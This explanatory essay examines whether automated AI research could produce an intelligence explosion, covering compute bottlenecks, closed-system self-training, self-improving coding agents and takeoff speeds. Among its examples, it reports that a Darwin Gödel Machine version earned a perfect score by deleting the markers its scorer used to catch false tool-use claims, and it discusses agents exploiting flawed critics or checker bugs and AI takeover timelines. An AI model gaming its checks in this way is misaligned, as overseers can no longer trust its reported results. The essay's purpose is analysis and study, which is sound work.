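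If the historical returns were below 1, progress on fixed inputs wouldn't explode in Trammell's model either. If they were above 1, the question would remain open, because human laboratories were mostly short of researchers and rarely came near the ceiling. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would separate the effect of crowding from that of research getting harder, which the historical data mix together.

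### Whether experiments would hold everything back

Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If the supply of chips for testing, the research compute, doesn't grow, a laboratory may end up with millions of researchers waiting to run experiments on the same chips.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher might learn from five well-chosen tests what a careless one learns from fifty. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, reports disagreement about how far small experiments could replace large ones. Most of the work in a small experiment is often writing the code, which AI could speed up. But some algorithms that work well at large scale don't work at small scale, so nobody would discover them with small tests.

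The answer again depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which can also exceed 1 here. A laboratory with enough labour can make up for a shortage of research compute if *σ* is above 1, but the shortage eventually limits progress if *σ* is below 1. Whitfill and Wu combined *σ* with the growth model to work out when progress on fixed hardware would explode. The table applies their conditions to the favourable case above, with *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.3.

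| Labour and research compute | Condition for acceleration | Length of each later doubling compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to substitute (σ above 1) | λ > β | 0.71 |
| In between (σ = 1), labour counting for half | λ/2 > β | 0.93 |
| Hard to substitute (σ below 1) | β < 0 | 1.23 |

The figures show what happens once labour is abundant. The bottom row applies only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So progress in the same laboratory explodes or slows down depending on *σ*.

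The estimate of *σ* is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies reacted by buying far more of it per employee, that would suggest that computing power and researchers can replace each other. This method gave a *σ* of 2.58, well into the range where a software explosion is possible.

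Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute by the number of experiments it could support at nearly the size of the largest models. This change is reasonable because those models keep growing, and a researcher who wants to improve them may need experiments of nearly that size. With this measure, their estimate of *σ* was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, more researchers would be useless without more experiments.

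The same purchases can support both answers. In an invented example, a company's wages double over several years, the price of computing power falls to a tenth of what it was, and the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it. The company also buys 100 times as much research compute per employee. Computing power has become 20 times cheaper relative to wages and the company has bought far more of it, which looks like easy substitution. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, or five times as much relative to wages, and the company still runs as many per employee as before, which makes experiments look indispensable.

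Neither estimate is solid. They rest on 27 data points, one for each company and year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. The biggest problem is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for it, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second calculation therefore has almost the same number on both sides, so its very close fit to the data is weak evidence that it is the right one. However, taking the size of the training runs into account changed the first version's answer, which should not have happened if that version were right.

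Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but this would mean experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, whereas the assumption was a third as much. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's results, but a change in the ratio over the years would, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it changed. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and research compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

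Even if research compute does set a limit, the limit may be high. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, *σ* is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If the two inputs start out equally important, the cap is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)},$$

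which is 32 when *σ* is 0.83, but only 4 when it is 0.67 and 2 when it is 0.5. At 30 times today's pace, a month would bring two and a half years of progress. That wouldn't be an unlimited explosion, but people who had to react to it would hardly notice the difference.

AIs that do research might also get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms don't increase the number of full-size experiments a company can run, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient to the same degree. But if AI got better at learning from experiments a thousandth of the size, the company could run more experiments. Their condition assumes that AI never gets better at this than people are, which is a strong assumption about an AI that is improving at everything else.

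Chips could also matter because algorithmic progress has mostly helped large models. Hans Gundlach and others found this in newer research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, and the first two rows in the table of returns also suggest it. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would help only with a bigger training run, so a company with fixed hardware would soon have algorithms it couldn't use. However, companies may have found such algorithms because they were planning ever larger runs. If their hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

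### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He wrote mainly about Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments, and some of his objections apply more strongly to the automated laboratory than others.

The first concerns the burden of proof. Thorstad wants extraordinary evidence for sustained accelerating growth because it is an extraordinary claim. Rapid growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed. Ord accepts that explosive growth would stop at some point, but he thinks a model can still be useful for the period before that. During such a period, the total improvement in a company's software would not have to be unprecedented. By one measure in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues,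 training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had become 700 times more efficient by 2026. Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement, would be only slightly more than that, although fitting them into a year or two would be extraordinary.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so handing them to AI wouldn't remove it. He is right, but the growth model already includes this effect as *β*, and Thorstad grants that many defenders of the hypothesis include it in their models too. The dispute is about how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the research force grows.

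His own example from the chip industry shows why that matters. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because the industry did about 18 times as much research. That is just over four doublings of research for about 21 doublings in transistors, so the returns were about 5. If transistors had been able to do chip research in proportion to their number, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. They couldn't, and software may have much lower returns than chips. But ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself imply that an automated laboratory would slow down.

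The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. It applies Amdahl's law to the parts of an algorithm instead of the steps of a project. Some parts have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. AI may rapidly improve the parts where a test quickly shows what works, until the other parts account for nearly all the computation. The acceleration then ends unless AI has learned to improve those as well. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result for AI development as a whole, which they expect to produce "growth spurts". With full automation, AI would work on every part, but it wouldn't necessarily make equal progress on all of them.

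Thorstad's point about physical constraints mostly affects other routes to an intelligence explosion. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. A laboratory on fixed hardware can improve without smaller transistors, cooler chips or new factories. Its chips still limit how many experiments it can run, so for software this objection reduces to the dispute about research compute.

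Finally, he argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. An automated laboratory partly escapes this problem, because doubling its efficiency lets it run twice as many researchers even if none of them gets smarter. But having more researchers is not the same as having superintelligence. The Epoch Capabilities Index follows the pattern Thorstad describes, rising about 4.5 points with every doubling, so even an explosion in efficiency would raise it much less sharply. Cunningham and colleagues had the most trouble estimating how much each point is worth in research.

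Thorstad criticises Chalmers for supporting his thesis with a single comparison, between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Turing worked at the very beginning of the field, when most of the easy discoveries were still available, so his success doesn't show that the same returns will last through many rounds of self-improvement. Estimates of the returns to software research cover a longer period, but they too come from one stretch of history, in which companies kept adding both people and chips. The data don't cover a laboratory that operates without adding either.

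## Whether a closed system can supply its own feedback and data

The automated laboratories in these models can still look things up. If they were also cut off from outside data, they could learn only from what they had at the start and what they worked out afterwards. They would need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and something new to learn from.

### Feedback, coverage and scale

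In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, works out what a closed system would need to supply its own feedback and data. The paper describes a system with no inputs or outputs. An agent learns inside it, and an observer outside measures the agent's performance. Because the system is closed, the observer's scores never reach the agent, so it has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic that grades its work.

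Schaul argues that the agent can master any skill if three conditions hold. Its internal feedback must be informative and keep matching what the observer wants, its experience must cover everything the observer cares about, and the system must have enough computing power and memory. Feedback and coverage are limits in principle, but Schaul treats computing power and memory as a practical limit that may disappear if computing keeps growing.

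Feedback is probably the harder problem, because a system that relies on feedback to correct its behaviour can't correct the feedback itself. If it trains against a flawed critic for long enough, it is likely to learn to exploit the flaw. Even good feedback doesn't guarantee that the system will explore widely enough. A critic that would rate a brilliant move above all others doesn't help if the system never tries that move.

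In 2024 Schaul thought that no existing way of training language models had good enough feedback for a closed system. Training a model to predict the next fragment of text keeps it close to real writing, but this task only loosely matches what people want and can't take the model beyond its training data. People's judgements match what they want, but asking for them means the system is no longer closed. Developers can train a second model to imitate those judgements and place it inside the system, but the first model can then learn to score well with it without doing what people want.

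Schaul proposes having the agent play many "language games", each with fixed rules and a score at the end, such as a debate or a negotiation. A reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for everything at once. Something still has to decide which games are worth playing. Schaul expects this to be easier because the system can judge a game after playing it for a while, but in a sealed system that judge also has to stand in for the observer. He adds that people who build a superintelligence will almost surely want to keep checking it from outside.

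### An agent that proves theorems

In Schaul's main example, the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The closed system contains the agent, a list of theorems and conjectures, a proof checker such as Lean that can verify every step of an argument, and an initially empty list of lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove larger ones. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement on the list of theorems and conjectures.

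Suppose that one statement on the list is that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To get from *n* to *n* + 1, the agent adds the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, and then needs to know that

$$n^2 + 2n + 1 = (n+1)^2.$$

It can prove this identity once, save it as a lemma and use it again whenever squares come up.

Lemmas can greatly shorten the search for a proof. If a proof has 40 steps, with ten options at each, a blind search might have to go through 10⁴⁰ sequences. If three lemmas split the proof into four parts of ten steps each, the total falls to 4 × 10¹⁰, which a computer can manage. But the agent has to think of the right three lemmas. Getting better at that would make it a better mathematician, and Schaul expects it to learn this as it goes.

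Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem because the checker is so reliable. But the reward counts new proofs, so the agent might earn it with trivial variations on proofs it already has. It might also keep extending algebra forever without reaching the mathematics needed for the Riemann hypothesis.

### How closed the real proof was

Two years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. He published it only as Lean code, which ran to about 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independently written checkers had accepted it.

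Schaul's observer would have been satisfied, but the process was far from closed. The exact statement to prove came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Claude had also learned from human mathematics, and the proof uses a great deal of it. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists the published results it relies on. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

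New ideas also came in from outside during the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Alpöge describes guiding the work from a simplified setting, where two different ideas were already present, to the right analogous situation. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when the rival company OpenAI announced a result that a sealed system would have missed, to 16 November.

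Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* likewise describes the result as apparently needing its human guide's expertise. In an earlier attempt described by Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a smaller result along the way. That fits Marcus's view, but one failed attempt is weak evidence about what a newer model could do.

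Quanta's dispatch treats the Riemann proof as an exception among recent AI results, and several others needed much less human help. As Torres recounts, OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. In August, Claude began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and finished after eleven days. Anthropic reports that people sometimes cheered the agents on or suggested what to do first, but contributed no mathematics and wrote only one line of Lean, which stated the theorem. A team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements, much as in Schaul's example. But Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents weren't looking for an unknown proof.

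OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, produced something new. According to the company's account, summarized in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once and had a proposed solution after 88 hours. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and an intermediate result about a simpler set of equations went back into the search. However, it is disputed how much came from outside the system. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has publicly questioned whether his and Alpöge's private sessions with OpenAI's coding tool informed the company's work.

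All these systems started from models trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics. They also produced theorems, whereas Schaul's agent is supposed to get better at proving them. So they are good evidence that AI can make a lot of progress in a domain with a reliable checker, but weaker evidence about whether a sealed system can improve itself.

The Riemann proof also shows that a checker can accept a proof that is needlessly long and does not yet help people understand the prime numbers. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic posted a shorter version, which Rubinstein puts at about 76,000 lines. Lean had accepted the original, which was more than 200 times as long, because it tests only whether each step is valid. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the proof as the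 least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced the same day.

Checkers also need maintenance. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good in 2026 at finding bugs, including bugs in the programs that check Lean proofs. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more independent checkers. There are now 36, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability. He has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. In a sealed system with a single faulty checker, though, the agent could score highest by exploiting the bug, and nobody outside could fix it.

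### What thinking alone can add

A more general objection to closed systems, which Yudkowsky dismissed, is that an isolated deterministic program can't improve much because it gains almost no Kolmogorov complexity.

The proof is short. Let *K*(*s*) be the complexity of a state *s*, the length in bits of its shortest program. Anyone who has the machine's starting state, *s*₀, can reproduce its state after *t* steps by running it for *t* steps. The only extra information they need is the number *t*, so

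$$K(s_t) \le K(s_0) + \log_2 t + 2\log_2 \log_2 t + c,$$

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *t*. Writing down *t* takes about log₂ *t* bits, and the smaller term is for marking where the number ends. After 10²⁴ steps, the two terms come to about 93 bits, which is less than the text of this sentence takes up.

The mathematics is right, but Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability. A machine can gain a million bits of it by recording a million coin flips, which teaches it nothing. A perfect Go player has very little. The rules fit on a page, and a short program could in principle find the best move by examining every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, because Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A strong player differs from the rulebook in having already done some of the useful computation. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a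 measure that reflects this work, "logical depth", which is roughly how long an object's shortest description takes to run. A sealed machine can gain a lot of depth while its complexity hardly changes.

The objection is much stronger for facts about the outside world. Let *W* be something the machine doesn't know, and let *I*(*W*; *S*) be the amount of information that its state *S* contains about *W*. A standard result called the data-processing inequality then says that

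$$I(W; S_t) \le I(W; S_0).$$

This holds even if the machine makes random choices. It may find something in its stored data that everyone had missed, because that information was there from the start. But if two theories fit all its data, more computation won't show which one is true. An isolated machine could therefore go much further in mathematics than in medicine.

In the 1940s, von Neumann considered why machines seem able to build only things simpler than themselves, while living things evolve into more complex ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, he thought this was true only of machines below a certain critical size. Above it, a machine could build a more complex successor, and the process could become "explosive". He assumed a practically unlimited supply of parts from outside. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improving AI may face a similar threshold, which a system would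 cross once it could access and simulate its own workings well enough to change them deliberately. They find no evidence that current language models have crossed it. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement, so even a system with perfect knowledge of itself would need tests.

### Go from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2017, is still the clearest example of a nearly closed system gaining skill. It started with the rules of Go and a neural network that played at random. Before each move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations. This search usually found a better move than the network's initial choice, so the network was trained on the search's choices and on who won each game, which in turn improved later searches.

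After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the older version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol and had learned partly from human games. A larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger program than that older version, by 89 games to 11. The larger network's playing strength rose steeply at first and then much more slowly.

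Go meets Schaul's conditions unusually well. Winning is exactly what the observer cares about, and a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength. People still supplied the rules, the learning method, the network's design and the chips. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go but not at designing Go programs, so its learning method stayed the same.

Even in Go, self-play can leave gaps in what a program learns. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a superhuman program that had learned mostly by playing itself. The attacker was otherwise a poor player, but by 2023 it was winning more than 97% of its games against KataGo by getting KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones. KataGo had played millions of games without learning to handle this tactic, presumably because it had rarely used the tactic against itself.

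### Training on one's own text

Language, unlike a game, has no rulebook or final score. If each model trains on the last one's writing, the results tend to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues took a small language model with 125 million parameters and trained it on Wikipedia articles. They then trained each new generation on text produced by the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

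Rare things disappear first. Suppose that 1% of sentences mention church towers, and each model learns from 100 sentences written by the one before. The chance that none of the 100 mentions a tower is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Once that happens, the next model trains on no text about towers, so neither it nor any later model will write about them. The real experiment used far more text, but every finite sample loses something. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a loss of information entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, and say it would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly.

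This is less of a threat to a sealed system than it looks, because sealing a system doesn't delete what it already has. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in the mix, the model got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens if each generation adds its text to the pile instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old. When the data accumulated, the error after *n* generations was the first generation's error multiplied by

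$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2},$$

which never exceeds about 1.64.

But a system can avoid decline without improving. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from a larger training set. To improve, a system has to select what it learns from. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and 30% are correct, a proof checker can reject the other 700, and the model can train on data that are better than its usual output.

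### Models that write their own exercises

Absolute Zero, a method Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets this kind of selection by running code. It trains a language model on exercises that the model itself writes. Each exercise has a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the model must work out one of the three from the other two. For example, if a program returns the second-largest number in a list and the input is 4, 9 and 2, the output is 4. The model gets no reward for proposing an exercise that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is higher the less often it succeeds, which favors exercises that are hard but possible.

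This training raised the average score on a set of mathematics and coding benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model that was already good at coding. Most of the gain was in mathematics, even though all the exercises were about code. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. People supplied the pretrained models, the three types of exercise and the code interpreter.

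Researchers disagree about how much such training adds to a model. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts, on average, has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in two, it looks far more capable, but it could already solve the problem. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. On that evidence, the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can take a system far beyond its starting point, so this may be a limit of current methods rather than of self-training.

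R-Zero, also from 2025, comes closer to a closed system by removing the code interpreter. The Solver answers each of the Challenger's mathematics problems many times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger is rewarded most when about half of the answers agree, and is penalized for writing problems that are too similar. Over three rounds, Chengsong Huang and colleagues raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model by about 6.5 points. But as the problems got harder, the Solver's most common answer was right less often, falling from about 79% of the time in the first round to 63% in the third.

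A vote can only reinforce the answer the model already gives most often. Suppose the Solver gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote is then right about 75% of the time with 11 attempts and about 98% with 101. If the Solver is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%, and training on the results makes the wrong answer more common. More computing power makes such a system more confident without making it more accurate, and the system has no internal way to distinguish this case from the first.

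### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that keeps an archive of its own versions, is named after a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His Gödel machine would rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never available for real software, so the newer system tries a change and measures the result.

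In 2025 experiments by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, ran for 80 rounds. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second coding benchmark. It had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to write several solutions and choose among them. The underlying language model never changed, which presumably limits how far the agent can improve through better tools.

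Selecting versions by their scores on a fixed outside benchmark can reward luck. Suppose 80 versions are equally good and each would solve 50% of such problems in the long run. If luck is independent for each version, the best score on a test of 200 problems would typically be more than 58%. This effect is far too small to explain a gain of 30 points, but it matters more as real gains get smaller, and a sealed system can't get a new test from outside.

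The system also found a flaw in its feedback. In one experiment, the researchers scored it on how rarely it falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect false claims. People discovered this by reading the code.

Later versions changed how the system selects and evaluates its own variants. The Huxley Gödel Machine rates each version by how well its descendants do rather than by its own score, because a version that codes well doesn't necessarily produce descendants that do. It got somewhat better results with less computing time. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, also lets the evaluators evolve. According to Zhang and colleagues, it does so in limited periods, which keeps the standard from shifting too unpredictably. A system that can revise its own standard could in principle replace a bad one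 with a better one. It could also move towards a standard that is easier to meet, and only an outside measurement would show which had happened.

### Which loops keep working

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, with a survey of 1,250 papers. It is also the source of Salvaggio's line about replacing human judgement. The survey ranks types of feedback by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own output at the bottom, and finds that self-improvement works better with more reliable feedback. Self-training works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but works less well in other areas.

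Models that revise their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail to correct their mistakes and sometimes make the answer worse. A study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs found that revision made the translations more fluent and closer to the reviser's own style, but did much less to make them accurate. Chen and colleagues call the most serious form of this failure a self-confirming loop, in which a system approves its own errors and then learns from them. Loss of diversity, another common failure, makes the loop harder to escape because the system stops producing alternatives that might expose the error.

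Most researchers have responded by using feedback and data from outside the system. Nearly all the surveyed papers test systems against a fixed outside standard while people check the results. New systems almost always criticize their own work using something external, such as the result of running the code or looking up a fact. Companies also pay human experts to write training tasks. As a result, there are few experiments with fully closed systems, but this doesn't show that such systems would fail. The survey also can't cover unpublished work at the leading companies, which may be further along.

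Liu and colleagues add that improving in one round doesn't guarantee improving in the next. Of the experiments discussed here, only AlphaGo Zero kept improving for long without outside data, and its feedback was perfect. Zhang and colleagues report that most self-improvement loops of language models level off quickly.

The prospect of an intelligence explosion depends partly on where AI research falls between Go and open-ended writing. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying, in response to the Riemann proof, that its methods should extend to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers it equally possible that this skill doesn't reach far beyond mathematics and coding.

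Unlike experiments in most sciences, AI experiments run on computers. A sealed data centre can therefore test whether a new training method is faster by training two models and timing them, though it can't find out how a new drug affects the liver. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the answer depends on the code and the chips, which are already inside. A sealed system could also test whether a change lets it run or train the same model with less compute, and the software explosion in Eth and Davidson's account could begin with such gains.

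It is harder to test from inside whether a new model is more capable. The system could measure how well the model predicts stored text, and it could set unlimited problems in mathematics and programming. It would have no comparable score for whether the model gives good medical advice or judges well which research matters. Chen and colleagues note that choosing what is worth evaluating comes before any evaluation, and that their ranking of feedback doesn't help with that choice. A closed system would have to rely on the standards it started with, or on new ones that nobody outside had checked.

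## How sudden the growth could be

If an automated laboratory has tests it can trust, and the returns to its research are high enough for each improvement to speed up the next, its progress would accelerate, but people might have decades to respond or only days.

### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

Growth is discontinuous if it jumps to a new level without passing through the levels in between. Fast growth can be continuous. If the neutron level in Fermi's reactor had doubled every tenth of a second, it would still have passed through every intermediate level, but too quickly for anyone to act.

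Writers on AI call the transition to very powerful AI a "takeoff", and "slow takeoff" has had two different meanings. According to the research project AI Impacts, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

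Suppose output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in four successive years, then by 100% in the fifth. Output grows 2.4-fold over the first four years, before it doubles in a single year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, although it would still seem fast to most people living through it. If growth jumped straight from 3% a year to 100%, the takeoff would be fast, and people would have less warning that growth was speeding up.

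In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) considered a slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it first, and a slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much. Byrnes's critics made a similar argument about half-finished algorithms. There are few historical precedents for a fast takeoff. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates of output that long ago are very rough.

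A gradual takeoff might arrive sooner than a sudden one, as *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how early AI speeds up AI research a little and later AI speeds it up many times over, so the last stages take much less time than people would expect. If takeoff depended on one missing insight instead, AI would help researchers less until somebody found it.

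Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Expecting continuous progress is therefore no reason to expect plenty of time.

### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Ord studies the most explosive possibilities by starting from a general rule,

$$\dot{A} = f(A),$$

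in which the speed of improvement depends only on the current capability, *A*. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, super-exponential growth has a rising one, and singular growth passes every finite level before some date. In the growth model for the automated laboratory, where *f*(*A*) is a power of *A*, all super-exponential growth is also singular. Ord shows that this is a consequence of the formula and isn't true in general.

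The table compares three rules. In each case, capability starts at 2 and doubles in the first year.

| Year | Speed proportional to A | Speed proportional to A log A | Speed proportional to A² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | no finite value |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | – |

With *A* log *A* growth, capability squares every year. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the growth is super-exponential. But each squaring takes a full year, and squaring 2 any finite number of times gives a finite number, so capability is finite on every future date.

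To test any other rule, we can add up the time that each small gain takes. At capability *A*, a gain of *dA* takes *dA*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

For the last column this comes to two years. For *A* log *A* the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity.

This kind of growth could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they benefited slightly from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this rule because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

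But small changes to the rule can change the kind of growth it produces. With *A*(log *A*)², growth is singular, while a modest tendency for ideas to get harder to find could make growth slower than exponential. If improvement were perfectly smooth, growth that is super-exponential but not singular would be unlikely.

### Why the loop has to get shorter

In practice, improvement comes in steps, because an AI company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Audio feedback also grows in steps. If a microphone picks up the sound from its own speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room before the system can amplify it again. Ord calls the time for one full turn of such a loop the *generation time*.

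If each generation takes a fixed time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. Only a finite number of generations fit before any future date, and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 2 and each generation adds the square of its current capability. It reaches 6 after one generation, then 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A smooth equation with the same growth rule would reach infinity after half a generation, before the step-by-step system had made its first improvement.

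The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum. For a singularity, Ord proves that the loop must meet two conditions. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th turn and Δ*A*ₙ is the gain from it, then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

Ord calls the first of these the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. It requires that all the turns together take a finite amount of time. If each turn takes half as long as the one before, the total is only twice the length of the first turn. But if the turns take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. A thousand turns take about 7.5 years, and a million take about 14.

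The second is the boundlessness condition, which requires that capability eventually pass every finite level. The gains don't have to grow. Adding one unit per turn is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on.

Two of Ord's examples show that easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In the first loop, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability *A* by 2 to the power *A*. This loop has no singularity because the total time is infinite. In the second, the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* to the power 1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This loop has a singularity because the total time is finite and capability still grows without limit.

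But whether a loop has a singularity is a poor guide to how abrupt its growth will be over the next few years, and so to which loop people should worry about. If both loops start at a capability of 1, each finishes four turns in just over two years. By then, the loop without a singularity has reached a number more than 600 digits long, while the other has reached about 3.1. The second loop's singularity comes about a century after the start.

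Short doubling times don't imply a singularity either. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but a different generation time. If every turn of the loop took a month and brought a bigger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time could shrink towards zero without a singularity.

### Solomonoff's four years

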